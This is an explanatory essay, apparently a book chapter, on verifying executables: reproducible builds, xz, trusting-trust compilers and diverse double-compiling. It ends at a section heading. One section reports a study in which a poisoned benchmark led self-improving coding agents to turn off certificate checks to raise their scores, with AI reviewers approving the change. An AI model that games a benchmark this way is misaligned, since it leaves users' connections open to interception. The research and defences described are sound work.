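Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010; first version 2001) that no obfuscator can make every program's code reveal no more than its inputs and outputs do. The proof centers on a program with two parts that share a secret password and a secret reply. The first part gives the reply to anyone who sends the password. The second takes another program as input and reveals a hidden bit if that program gives the right reply to the password. Anyone who has the code,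 however scrambled, can feed the first part to the second and learn the bit, whereas someone who can only send inputs would have to guess the password.

This result helps inspectors very little. Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as "somewhat contrived" and note that it does not rule out other ways of making programs unintelligible. They also suggested weaker definitions, including one that became known as indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, no efficient inspector can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. An efficient inspector cannot rely on methods such as trying every key, which become impractically slow as the problem gets larger. A 2013 paper on obfuscation by Garg, Gentry and four colleagues prompted a burst of progress, according to *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*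 (Barak, 2016). Cryptographers have since based obfuscation schemes on better-studied assumptions.

The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation does not directly cover backdoors, because a clean service and a backdoored one give different outputs on the trigger. But cryptographers have extended it to programs that differ on only one input. Any efficient inspector that could tell the scrambled versions of two such programs apart could also be used to find that input efficiently. If the trigger is long and the program checks it only against a hash, nobody has an efficient way to find it. So if secure indistinguishability obfuscation exists, a hostile producer could in principle write a backdoored service that no efficient inspector could distinguish from a clean one.

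A more capable AI inspector would not change this, because it would also have to be efficient. Nir Shavit's plan to use AI tools to establish whether unreadable programs are safe is therefore limited in principle when the producer is hostile.

The result has much less bearing on ordinary programs. The known constructions make even simple programs enormously larger and slower, so a dose calculator protected this way would look very strange, and the evaluator could refuse it for that reason alone. The theory provides no guarantees about code that is merely hard to read, whether a compiler or a model produced it. With enough effort, analysts regularly make sense of such code, despite Barak and colleagues' joke that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs".

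These results apply to an inspector who has to judge whatever program arrives. An evaluator can set conditions on what to accept, and an honest producer can still supply a proof or write the program in a form that is easy to check.

### Matching claims to methods

Evaluators can choose from seven main methods. Each table entry gives the part of a claim that a method addresses, regardless of how well it does so. A dash means people do not normally use the method for that claim.

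| Method | Provenance | Correspondence | Bounded property | No hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding from source and comparing bytes | which source and tools produced the file | to the source | – | code added after the build |
| Checking the build tools | whether the tools are what they should be | to the source | – | code that the tools insert |
| Disassembly and lifting | – | raw material for a comparison | which instructions and system calls appear | suspicious instructions |
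| Decompilation | – | by reading the recovered code | by reading the recovered code | by reading the recovered code |
| Testing and audit | – | on the inputs tried | on the inputs tried | search for triggers and unexplained code |
| Proof | – | to a source or specification | the property stated | only against a complete specification |
| Restricted code formats | – | – | the rules that the format enforces | – |

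## Rebuilding the executable from source and comparing the bytes

When a producer supplies source code with an executable, the evaluator can check whether they match by rebuilding the source and comparing the result with the supplied file. Comparing bytes avoids the limits Rice's theorem puts on judging a program's behaviour, because identical files contain the same program.

The comparison only works if the same source always produces the same file. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the files bit for bit.

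### From fixed inputs to matching hashes

To fix the inputs, the evaluator first records a hash of the exact source version, including every library that the build copies in. The evaluator also records the exact versions and settings of the compiler and of the linker, which joins compiled pieces into one executable. Debian, a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of packages, records the build environment in a `.buildinfo` file when it first builds a package. Levsen's rebuilding service reads that file, recreates the environment, builds the package again and compares the result with the file that Debian distributes.

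Nix, the package manager of the Linux system NixOS, is stricter. Its build recipes list every input, and builds run in a sandbox that blocks access to anything else. NixOS gives these commands for checking a package, in this case a small program called `hello`:

```
nix-build . -A hello
nix-build . -A hello --check --keep-failed
diffoscope /nix/store/...-hello /nix/store/...-hello.check
```

The first command builds the program, and the second builds it again and keeps the new copy if it differs. The last runs diffoscope, which unpacks nested archives and compares files according to their type. If a supplier had shipped the altered version of `max`, comparing hashes would show only that the files differ. Diffoscope would show `gt` in one file where the other has `hi`.

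Someone other than the producer should do the rebuilding, on machines that the producer doesn't control. Agreement among several rebuilders is better evidence, provided they are independent. Skrimstad (2018), in *Improving Trust in Software through Diverse Double-Compiling and Reproducible Builds*, compares this to asking two people to recommend a computer repairer, whose agreement counts for less if they share an employer. Levsen asks other people to run rebuilding services so that Debian's users don't have to trust only him.

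### Why honest builds differ

Two builds of the same source often differ for harmless reasons. For example, a C compiler replaces `__DATE__` in the source with the date of compilation, so a program that uses it compiles to different bytes on different days.

| Cause | What the comparison shows | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date or time | two dates in the same place, perhaps in a version message | give every build the same fixed date |
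| Folder path | two folder names, such as `/home/anna/app` and `/build/app` | build in the same folder, or have the compiler replace the path |
| Order of files | the same functions at different addresses, with different jumps between them | sort the list of files before using it |
| Parallel work | pieces in a different order, in some rebuilds but not others | combine results in a fixed order |
| Details of the machine | a different system version, time zone or number of processors | hide these details or fix their values |
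| Random build ID | two unrelated strings of digits | calculate the ID from the file's contents |

Levsen's slide of common causes of mismatches lists "timestamps" six times, then build paths, then "all the rest". Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, looked for the causes in 86,317 packages that had failed to match. To find build dates, they searched the differences for "2024", the year of all their rebuilds and none of the original builds. They found dates in 14.8% of the packages. Environment variables (settings that the system passes to programs) and build IDs each appeared in 2.2%, and details of the machine's operating system in 1.3%. Together, these checks found a cause for only 19.7% of the packages, which leaves people to explain the rest by hand.

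Finding one harmless difference does not show that the rest of the file is unaltered. Suppose the supplier's executable has a different build date from the rebuilt one and also contains the altered `max`. The hashes would differ even without the alteration, so an evaluator who noticed the date and stopped looking would approve the altered program. It is safer to rebuild with the same date and keep removing causes of difference until the bytes match.

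Rebuilding a byte-identical file isn't always practical. Reproducible Builds (2026), the monthly report of the project that develops diffoscope, describes a study of 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files for only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. The researchers then wrote a tool that applies explicit rules about which differences are harmless. Among rebuilds whose source matched, it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% as equivalent. These rules make the check much more useful, but they must also be trusted, because a rule that is too generous could let a malicious change through.

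### How often rebuilding succeeds

Debian's results are much better than PyPI's. In May 2026, Levsen's service could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PCs and servers in forky, the next version of Debian, and 98.3% of those that run on any processor. For trixie, the current stable version, the figures were 95.6% and 91.7%. The rate for trixie's security updates was lower, at about 83%, but only 15 to 17 source packages caused the failures.

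These figures come from recreating Debian's original build as closely as possible. The project also runs a stress test that varies the build conditions to expose hidden causes of mismatch. Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of forky's packages for PCs and servers as reproducible in that test. An evaluator checking a particular file needs to recreate the original build, while the stress test is more useful to developers who want their builds to keep matching on other people's machines.

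Debian has also started to make reproducibility a condition of release. On 10 May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Its software now blocks new packages from entering forky if the rebuilding service can't reproduce them, and blocks updates to existing packages that are no longer reproducible. Packages already in forky that were never reproducible can stay for now. In a follow-up message, Gevers invited developers to request exceptions for packages they can't fix.

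Malka and his colleagues tested whether old NixOS packages could still be rebuilt identically, using 17 snapshots of the package collection spaced about four months apart from July 2017 to April 2023. Between June and October 2024 they ran 709,816 builds, which took 14,296 hours, and compared the results with the files that NixOS had originally published. More than 99% of the packages still built. The share that matched bit for bit rose from 69% to about 91% over the period, apart from a sharp drop in June 2020 caused by an update to pip, Python's package installer. Only 6% of Python packages matched in that snapshot, but 98% did by April 2023.

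The study would not have detected a compiler that had been tampered with in NixOS's official store. To run the builds independently of one another, the researchers downloaded the tools and source for each one from that store, so the rebuilt files would have matched anyway. Engelen (2025), in *Reproducing the NixOS Minimal ISO*, reduced this dependence by starting from a NixOS system from 2020 and building nearly everything needed for a small installation disc. The result matched the official disc, though a few packages, including the Go compiler, still came from ready-made binaries.

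Builds can also stop working as the software they depend on disappears. Reproducible Builds reports on researchers who tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that F-Droid, an open-source app store, had once confirmed as reproducible. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those matched, so about 78% passed overall. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. An evaluator who may need to repeat the check in five years should therefore keep copies of the tools and libraries as well as the source.

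### What rebuilding would have caught in xz

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression program used by most Linux systems. He had noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). In one comparison, a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. A maintainer calling himself Jia Tan had added the backdoor after spending years gaining the project's trust (Malka, 2025, *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*). It allowed anyone with a particular key to run commands on an affected machine.

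Most of the malicious code was in xz's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The lines that extracted it during a build were only in the release archives, which Jia Tan prepared and signed. Many Linux distributions built xz from those archives. The extraction script added the backdoor only on certain systems and only during a Debian or RPM package build (RPM is the format used by Fedora and others). Freund suspected that the last condition was meant to hinder investigators.

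Debian's rebuilding procedure would not have caught this, because the attacker had compromised the source and rebuilding does not check whether the source is trustworthy. A careful rebuilder would have used the same archive in the same kind of environment and produced the same backdoored file, so the hashes would have matched.

Malka instead proposes building xz once from the release archive and once from the repository, then comparing the results. He tried this on the malicious version in NixOS, and at first the two files were identical because the backdoor did not activate there. When he set a variable to imitate an RPM build, the backdoored library was 258 kilobytes instead of 210 and contained an extra function, `_get_cpuid`. Malka admits that he would not have found the backdoor with this method without that adjustment. The method would also have failed if Jia Tan had put the extraction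 lines in the repository, although other developers would then have had a better chance of seeing them.

Rebuilding the release archive itself would help. The database project PostgreSQL has made its release archives reproducible, so anyone can check that they came from the public repository. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) argues that this would save auditors effort, because they could review the real source instead of the many generated files that release archives usually contain.

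Reproducibility was also useful after the discovery. Patrakov (2024) compared a suspect version of xz from Arch Linux with its replacement and found that their disassembly was identical, so either both contained the backdoor or neither did. Since the script activated only in Debian and RPM builds, he concluded that neither did. Identical instructions would not clear every file, because programs with the same instructions can behave differently if their data differ.

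Rebuilding can help against an attacker who controls only the build. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders planted software on the company's build system that swapped in a malicious source file during compilation. A rebuild on a clean machine from the company's own source would have produced a different executable. Rebuilding doesn't help against an attacker who controls the source, as in the xz case. *Reproducible Builds* (2024), a blog post published two months after Freund's discovery, goes further than that case supports when it dismisses the practice as having "no impact on the security of a supply chain".

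### Huawei's source and Britain's networks

A vendor of closed software can let a trusted customer make the same comparison. Britain attempted this with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examine the source code of products used in British networks. A board led by the British government has overseen the centre since 2014 and publishes reports on it.

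The staff could read the source, but they also had to show that the software running in the networks was built from it. The board calls this "binary equivalence". The board reported in 2019 that attempts to establish it had exposed wider flaws in how Huawei built its software, including poor version control and old tools that did not always give the same output twice. Until Huawei fixed these flaws, the board could not be confident that its experts had examined the code in use.

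These reviewers had the source, a dedicated laboratory and the vendor's cooperation, yet for years they could not match the source to the executable. An evaluator with less leverage should test whether the build is reproducible before paying anyone to review the source.

Matching files would not have settled the other questions about Huawei. The 2019 report also described 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in one product, which people found by examining the code. A reproducible build would have given them confidence that the equipment had the same problem, but it would not have revealed the problem.

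### Signed build records

Rebuilding takes a lot of resources, so many organisations rely on signed records of the original build. In the open in-toto format, a record typically contains the hashes of the finished files and a statement of how they were produced, with a digital signature covering both. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a build record should contain, such as the source, the settings and the identity of the build service. It also has levels for how well the service protects the record. At the lowest level, a record only has to exist, while at higher levels the build service signs it and prevents the people who requested the build from forging it.

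Such a record is evidence only of provenance. Jia Tan's signatures on the xz archives were genuine, and a well-protected build service would likewise have produced an accurate, properly signed record of building xz from a malicious archive.

Records are more informative when they come from people who rebuilt the software themselves. The rebuilding program behind Levsen's service can issue in-toto records (Reproducible Builds, 2025). *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a similar system for NixOS, in which each builder signs a statement linking the hash of a build recipe to the hashes of the resulting files. A trial version has collected more than 150,000 reports. If several independent builders sign the same hashes, an attacker would have had to compromise all of them, or something they share, to substitute a different file.

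### Replaying a model

If a model wrote the executable directly, the evaluator could try to generate the file again, treating the model as the compiler and the prompt as the source. This requires the exact model weights, the full prompt (including any hidden instructions from the provider), and the same sampling settings and random seed. If the model used tools or searched the web, the evaluator also needs a record of every result it received.

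Even with all of this, the output may differ because of rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model does billions of such calculations to score the possible next tokens. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it generates afterwards may then differ.

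In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured this by sending the same prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, one of the models that did poorly in Chacón Sartori's tests. The model was set to always pick the highest-scoring token, so every answer should have been the same, but there were 80 different answers. The company traced the problem to the way servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server and can change the order of the additions. When the engineers rewrote the calculations to use the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of their method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

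Exact replay is therefore possible, at least on the same kind of hardware, and the overhead is small for a file generated only once. Access to the model is a harder problem. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their leading models, so only they could do the replay, and the evaluator would have to take their word for the result. They may also withdraw a model, as happened with Fable 5. With an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power could keep a copy and repeat the generation later.

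#### A prompt leaves the program open

A successful replay is good evidence that a particular model produced these bytes from this prompt and that nobody altered them afterwards. It is much weaker evidence that the program is correct, because a prompt does not determine a program's behaviour the way source code does.

Suppose the prompt was "write a function that returns the larger of two 32-bit numbers". The model might produce the middle instruction 1a81c000, which treats the numbers as signed, or 1a818000, which treats them as unsigned. Both are reasonable, and a replay would confirm whichever one the model had given. The C version leaves no such choice, because `int` is signed. A compiler that produced 1a818000 from it would be wrong under the rules of the language.

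Replay also repeats mistakes. An exact replay would have reproduced Claude's recurring one-bit error every time, and the matching hashes could have made the file look more trustworthy. The same applies to a backdoor that someone has trained a model to insert.

A more detailed prompt could narrow the range of executables that fit it, and a complete one would amount to a specification. The evaluator would then need to test or prove that the executable meets the specification, because generating the same bytes again would not show that it does.

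It is usually simpler to have the model write source code and to compile that with an ordinary reproducible build. The evaluator can then keep the source and does not need to replay the model, because this check does not depend on how the source was produced. This also works for assembly language or LLVM IR, but a match then only connects the executable to text that few people can read.

### A match with source that nobody has read

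Levsen warns that insecure software remains insecure even when it builds reproducibly. If nobody has read the source, matching bytes are no evidence that the program behaves well. The ward's dosing service could match an executable rebuilt from C files that contain a backdoor.

The match is still useful because people can examine the source instead of the machine code and apply what they find to the file in use. If a reviewer later finds a fault in the source, the hospital will know that its copy has it too, and its engineers can correct the source and build a replacement. Customers can also compare hashes to check that the vendor has not given one of them a special version.

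Even when the source is well reviewed, rebuilders who start with the same tampered build tool could all produce the same backdoored files, with matching hashes. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that a single tampered tool can survive repeated rebuilds from clean source and put a backdoor into almost every program on an installation disc.

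## Checking the build tools: trusting-trust attacks and their counters

The idea of a build tool that tampers with its own replacement comes from a security review of Multics, an operating system that the US Air Force ran at the Pentagon. Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis*, pointed out that an attacker can hide a backdoor by altering an executable and leaving its source alone, but will lose it when somebody recompiles the program. A backdoor in the compiler avoids this problem. Most of the Multics core was written in the language PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. A tampered compiler could therefore add a backdoor whenever it compiled the operating system, and pass the tampering on to each new version of itself.

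Karger and Schell also tested whether anyone would notice an altered executable. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they recall planting a harmless backdoor in the Multics development system at MIT. The manufacturer, Honeywell, then delivered the backdoor to the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after their report came out, although the report contained a hint. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source so that the system could be recompiled. Recompiling would have removed this backdoor, which did not copy itself, but a tampered compiler would have put it back.

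### A backdoor with no trace in the source

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built such a compiler and explained it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). The lecture develops the argument in three stages.

Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust" begins with the puzzle of writing a program that prints its own source code exactly. Such a program is possible, and it can carry any amount of extra material, which it also reproduces.

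Next, Thompson shows that a compiler can retain information that is no longer in its source. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, character number 11. When Thompson added `\v` to the C compiler, which is itself a C program, he first had to put the number 11 in the compiler's source. Once he had compiled and installed that version, he could replace the 11 with `\v`, because the new compiler already translated `\v` to 11. Every later compiler still produced 11, even though the number was no longer in the source.

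In the last stage Thompson applies both ideas to an attack. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it produced a version that also accepted a password he had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this, so he added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He compiled this source once, installed the executable and deleted both changes from the source. After that, the source of both programs was clean, but the installed compiler still produced tampered executables from it.

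A trusting-trust attack is a compromise in a build tool that copies itself into later versions of the tool, even when they are built from clean source. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code. He added that he could have put the attack in any program that handles other programs, or even in a processor's microcode, where it would be harder to find. He remembered reading about the idea in an Air Force document whose title he had lost, and Karger and Schell later sent him a copy of their report.

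*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) reports that Thompson tried the compiler on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected the attack. The attack is fragile because the compiler has to recognise both the login program and its own source, and an innocent rewrite of either could stop it working. But an attacker can include several ways of recognising each, and programmers may take an occasional failure for an ordinary bug.

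### Compiling twice with an independent compiler

Having a suspect compiler compile its own source and checking that the result is identical to the compiler would not expose Thompson's compiler, because it would put the tampering back into the new copy. Wheeler's test, diverse double-compiling, adds an unrelated second compiler. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a few sentences in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out in detail.

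Call the suspect compiler A and the independent one T. In the simplest case, A's makers say that they produced it by compiling its source with an earlier copy of the same compiler. The test is then:

```
B = compile(source of A, using T)
C = compile(source of A, using B)
compare C with A, byte for byte
```

A and B will almost certainly contain different instructions, because compilers can translate the same source in different ways, as with `max`. But if A has not been tampered with, A and B are translations of the same source, so they must produce the same output from the same input. The second step uses B to compile the source of A. A was supposedly produced from that same input, so C should be identical to A.

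If A contains Thompson's additions, B is still clean, because the additions are not in the source and T does not insert them. C is therefore clean too, so it differs from A.

If A's makers built it with a different compiler or an older version of A, the evaluator needs that parent compiler's source too. T first compiles the parent's source, and the resulting compiler then compiles A's source.

#### What has to be true, and what a match proves

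The argument has three main assumptions. First, T, the computer it runs on and the program that compares the files must contain nothing that would affect the result of this test. T can be slow, and it can contain bugs or even a backdoor, provided that they do not affect the result. Second, T must interpret the source as intended, including any non-standard language features. Third, the compiler that the source describes must always give the same output for the same input.

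If these assumptions hold and the files match, A does what its source specifies. Wheeler proved this formally with an automated theorem prover. The source could still contain a backdoor, so somebody has to read it, and for the general case they have to read the parent's source too. They have to do this for every release, because an attacker could put self-copying code into one version of the source and remove it from the next. A reviewer who read only the later version would miss it. Repeating the double-compilation for each release would catch the tampered executable.

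A mismatch shows only that at least one assumption was false. Wheeler's tests on real compilers produced several harmless mismatches. He could not reproduce Fedora Linux's copy of GCC because the Fedora project had not recorded enough about how it built the file. He therefore built his own copy of GCC, using Intel's C compiler as T. He chose an old version, 3.0.4, partly because Intel's compiler could not easily compile newer ones. The files still differed, and after a long search he found that GCC's build procedure reused one library instead of rebuilding it as the manual described. When he corrected the procedure, every byte matched.

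He also tried the method on two small Lisp compilers written by another researcher, one clean and one with a Thompson-style backdoor. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source. The result of double-compiling matched the clean compiler but not the backdoored one, and the differing code referred to a login program, which a compiler does not need to treat specially.

#### Why not just use the trusted compiler?

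Even a trustworthy T may be a poor choice for compiling everything, because it only has to compile one piece of source correctly and may be slow or produce slow programs. A small compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness would be a good choice for T. Relying on T for everything would also make it the new target, whereas to escape double-compiling, an attacker has to tamper with both A and T in ways that give identical results.

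This favours the defender, who can choose T after the attack has taken place, repeat the test with several compilers, or write one and keep it secret. Wheeler says that if nobody has proved T trustworthy, a match is not a mathematical proof, "but more like a legal one". Each independent match makes it less plausible that somebody tampered with every compiler in the same way.

### Starting from a few hundred bytes

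Another approach is to reduce the number of ready-made executables that anyone has to trust. Building a compiler requires a compiler, and building the rest of an operating system requires other tools, so every system starts from a bootstrap seed, the set of ready-made binaries used to build everything else. The seed for NixOS contains about twenty programs, including a C compiler, which is more machine code than anyone could realistically check by reading.

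The Bootstrappable Builds project encourages developers to shrink their binary seeds. The most striking result so far is in GNU Guix, a package manager and Linux system similar to NixOS. Malka and colleagues report that Guix's seed is a few hundred bytes and that everything above it, including the C compiler, is built from human-readable source. Since the `max` function takes twelve bytes, a specialist could read a seed of a few hundred bytes instruction by instruction.

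This removes the need for a trustworthy second compiler, but people still have to read the source at every stage. The seed also runs on an existing computer, and examining its bytes would not reveal tampering in the processor's microcode, as Thompson pointed out. The two approaches work well together. The Camlboot developers, who build the OCaml compiler from source in a similar way, also check the result by diverse compilation.

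### Tampering after the compiler has finished

In the NixOS attack, Malka and his colleagues tampered with strip, the utility that removes names and debugging information from finished executables, rather than with the compiler. They assumed an attacker who could replace one program in the bootstrap seed but could not change any source code or build instructions.

NixOS builds strip from source more than once as it assembles its standard tools, and each time the previous copy of strip processes the new one. The tampered copy added its extra code to the next copy, which did the same to the one after that. The final set of tools no longer referred to the seed, but its copy of strip still contained the code. NixOS runs strip on nearly every package it builds, so the code spread to the rest of the system.

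The researchers built a complete graphical installation disc this way. Of the 3,791 programs on it that they could run from the command line, 3,790 printed a harmless message contained in the extra code. The exception was Firefox, because its build instructions turn strip off. Every package built successfully. During the builds, the copy of the extra code in strip added itself to new files but printed no message. No test failed when the researchers ran NixOS's own tests of the finished system, which include installing it from scratch and using its graphical programs. The tests check that programs work, and each affected program worked as usual after running the extra code.

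Thompson's compiler had to recognise its own source, but strip works on finished files, so changes to the source do not disrupt the attack. The attack affected programs in C, Rust, Go and other languages. The prototype handles only certain kinds of executable and is deliberately easy to spot, and other Linux systems may not use strip in the same way. But Malka and colleagues found at least one other NixOS utility that could carry the same attack. An evaluator should therefore list the compiler and every tool that writes to the finished file.

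#### Would double-compiling have caught it?

Malka and colleagues say that neither of the usual checks would detect a tampered copy of strip. Rebuilding from the same seed reproduces the tampering. Double-compiling changes the compiler but not strip, so the same tampered copy would process both sets of files being compared.

This is true of double-compiling as people have usually done it. In his GCC test, Wheeler trusted the assembler, the linker and the operating system, and left them out. But his dissertation explains how to deal with tampering outside the compiler. The evaluator can run the test on a different operating system and processor, or widen the meaning of "compiler" to include any other suspect software, up to everything on the machine.

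For NixOS, this would mean replacing the whole seed with a compiler, a strip and other utilities from an unrelated system. The evaluator would use these to build the NixOS tools from source, use the results to build the tools again, and compare this second build with the official tools. The first new copy of strip would be clean, because neither its source nor the unrelated strip contained the extra code. The second would be clean too and would differ from the tampered official copy.

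So the attack defeats the narrow version of the test but not the wide one. The wide version is much more work, and Wheeler left recompiling a whole operating system for future research. Any file that the build copies from the seed without rebuilding could cause a harmless mismatch, as the library did in GCC, and somebody would have to track down the cause of each mismatch.

A seed of a few hundred bytes would also have blocked this route. The attack needs a prebuilt copy of strip that the system uses before building its own, and a seed that small has no room for one.

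### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

AI models are now part of the software toolchain, and some help write their own successors. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, note that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, writes much of the code for its later versions, though people review that code. They investigated whether an attacker with no access to a self-improving coding agent could corrupt it.

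A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that gives it instructions and tools. The three research systems in the study attempt a set of benchmark tasks, examine their failures and then rewrite their own instructions or tools to do better, leaving the model unchanged. The attacker controls only the benchmark.

Roesner and Kohno's main benchmark concerned certificates, which let a program confirm that it has reached the real website. The tasks were to write code that fetches data from a secure site, but the test servers all had certificates that an ordinary check would reject, so the code could pass only by turning the check off. That can be reasonable for a test server, but on the open internet it lets an attacker intercept the connection.

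The researchers then gave the modified agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, using sites with valid certificates. Two of the systems, SICA and Hyperagents, turned the check off in all 30 answers in every run, including the runs that used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025. Agents that had practised on a clean version of the benchmark never turned it off.

#### Where the attack failed

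The third system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in its original form, resisted the attack. Its instructions were to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks. Roesner and Kohno had to rewrite those instructions to continue, which a real attacker in their scenario could not do. Even then, the result depended on the model. With Qwen3.5-397B, the agent built and used a tool that produced unsafe code. With gpt-oss-120b, it built an unsafe tool in one of two runs but never used it. With Sonnet 4.5, the tools it built were safe by default.

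The kind of flaw also affected how often the attack worked. The researchers started with five and dropped three after early trials. A fourth, the closest to Thompson's attack, was a backdoor that released private data in response to a keyword. It rarely worked, because the agents tended to treat the keyword as a peculiarity of the practice tasks. Turning off a certificate check is common in the code that models are trained on, and it usually causes no visible failure. Based on these results, the researchers chose two more flaws of this familiar sort, and both worked at least some of the time.

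Automatic review did not reliably help. In SICA, three AI reviewers examine each proposed change. In the Qwen runs, all three supported turning the check off everywhere because doing so raised the score. The researchers then added a reviewer whose only job was to veto security problems. It approved the unsafe change in the first round and objected in the second, after which the agent's answers were safe.

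#### What it took to remove the flaw

Roesner and Kohno also let one contaminated agent from each system continue improving itself on other benchmarks. The table gives the number of unsafe answers out of 30.

| System and model | After the poisoned benchmark | Then a clean version | Then a general security benchmark | Then a benchmark designed to remove this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered), Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
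| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Clean tasks had almost no effect, because an agent that skips the check still fetches the data and gets full marks. The general security benchmark included a certificate task, but its wording often failed to trigger the unsafe habit, so the agents were under little pressure to change. Only the benchmark that the researchers designed with knowledge of the flaw made a large difference. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the unsafe instruction. SICA kept a more limited version of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its unsafe tool alongside a new, safe one.

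The comparison with Thompson is limited because his compiler actively reinserted the backdoor, whereas these agents kept a bad instruction because nothing pushed them to remove it. The instruction was also in plain English or readable code, and the agents wrote their answers in Python, so a person reading either could have found the problem. If a similar agent wrote executables directly, its instructions would still be readable, but anyone reviewing its output would have to notice the missing check in machine code.

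### Comparing the answers of several models

A second model might expose a tampered one, much as a second compiler can expose a tampered compiler. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) proposes a similar method, in which several models from different developers each write code for the same request. Each model then rates the others' answers by how likely it would have been to write them itself, and the user takes the answer with the best average rating.

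More exactly, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. For an answer *c* with |*c*| tokens, each of the other models computes

*L* = (1/|*c*|) × the sum of log *P*(token | the request's earlier output tokens)

and the answer's score is the average of −*L* over those models. The lowest score wins. If one model has inserted something malicious, the others should find it improbable, which would raise the score of that answer.

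Comparing the outputs of two models given the same request is a much weaker test than double-compiling, because the outputs will not be identical. Two compilers also produce different bytes from the same source, but Wheeler's method solves this by compiling twice. The first compilation builds two compilers from the same source, so they must behave the same way and produce identical bytes in the second. A prompt does not determine a program in this way, so comparing the models' outputs can measure only how usual the code looks.

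Averaging over the whole answer also hides small changes, as McDanel acknowledges by assuming that any malicious change is large relative to the code. Suppose the other models give one malicious token a probability of 1 in 1,000, but would have given the harmless token 1 in 2. This lowers the sum of the logarithms by about 6.2. In a function of 50 tokens, the score rises by 0.12, which might be noticeable. In a program of 10,000 tokens, it rises by 0.0006, too little to distinguish from ordinary differences in style. Changing "greater than" to "higher" in one instruction is a change of this size. However, a harmless but unusually clever routine could score badly throughout.

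McDanel also assumes that the models do not share hidden flaws, but evidence from ordinary software suggests caution. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Wheeler discusses, different programmers wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Wheeler argues that this does little harm to double-compiling, which is meant to detect deliberate tampering and needs two compilers to agree on only one piece of source. Comparing models has no such protection, because the models have to be right about every new request.

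Knight and Leveson studied human programmers, but AI models may well have more in common with each other than those programmers did, since developers train them on much of the same public code. In the certificate attack, SICA learned the same unsafe habit whether it ran on Qwen or Claude, so two agents that had practised on the same poisoned benchmark could agree on the same unsafe code.

McDanel's paper contains no experiment, so it gives no measure of how often the method would catch a real backdoor. It is also hard to find enough models that can judge machine code competently. Four of the six models in Chacón Sartori's tests failed most of their attempts to edit a small executable. Disagreement between models could still justify a closer look at a file, but their agreement is weak evidence that the file is safe.

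### Why double-compiling cannot clear a program without source

Double-compiling requires source code. If the ward's dosing service came from C code, the evaluator could use the method to check the C compiler, then rebuild the service and know that the build tools had added nothing. If a model wrote the service directly as machine code, there is no source to give the independent compiler. Asking the model for C code afterwards would not help much. A second compiler could translate it, but there would be no reason to expect the result to match the original bytes, which were not compiled from that code.

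The evaluator also cannot double-compile the model, because no readable source determines what it will write. The model's behaviour comes from a vast number of numerical weights, and McDanel considers it infeasible to find hidden behaviour by inspecting them directly.

The method is still useful for checking the tools the evaluator uses to examine the file, as long as their source is available. The first of these is usually a disassembler. It is worth checking because, according to Wheeler, Thompson also tampered with the disassembler so that it would hide what his compiler had added to the altered programs.

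## Recovering the instructions: disassembly and binary lifting

A disassembler turns the bytes of an executable into a list of instructions. When there is no source, every later check starts from that list, so mistakes in it affect all of those checks. Even a disassembler that nobody has tampered with makes mistakes, because an executable can mix instructions with data without marking which is which.

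### Five bytes and several readings

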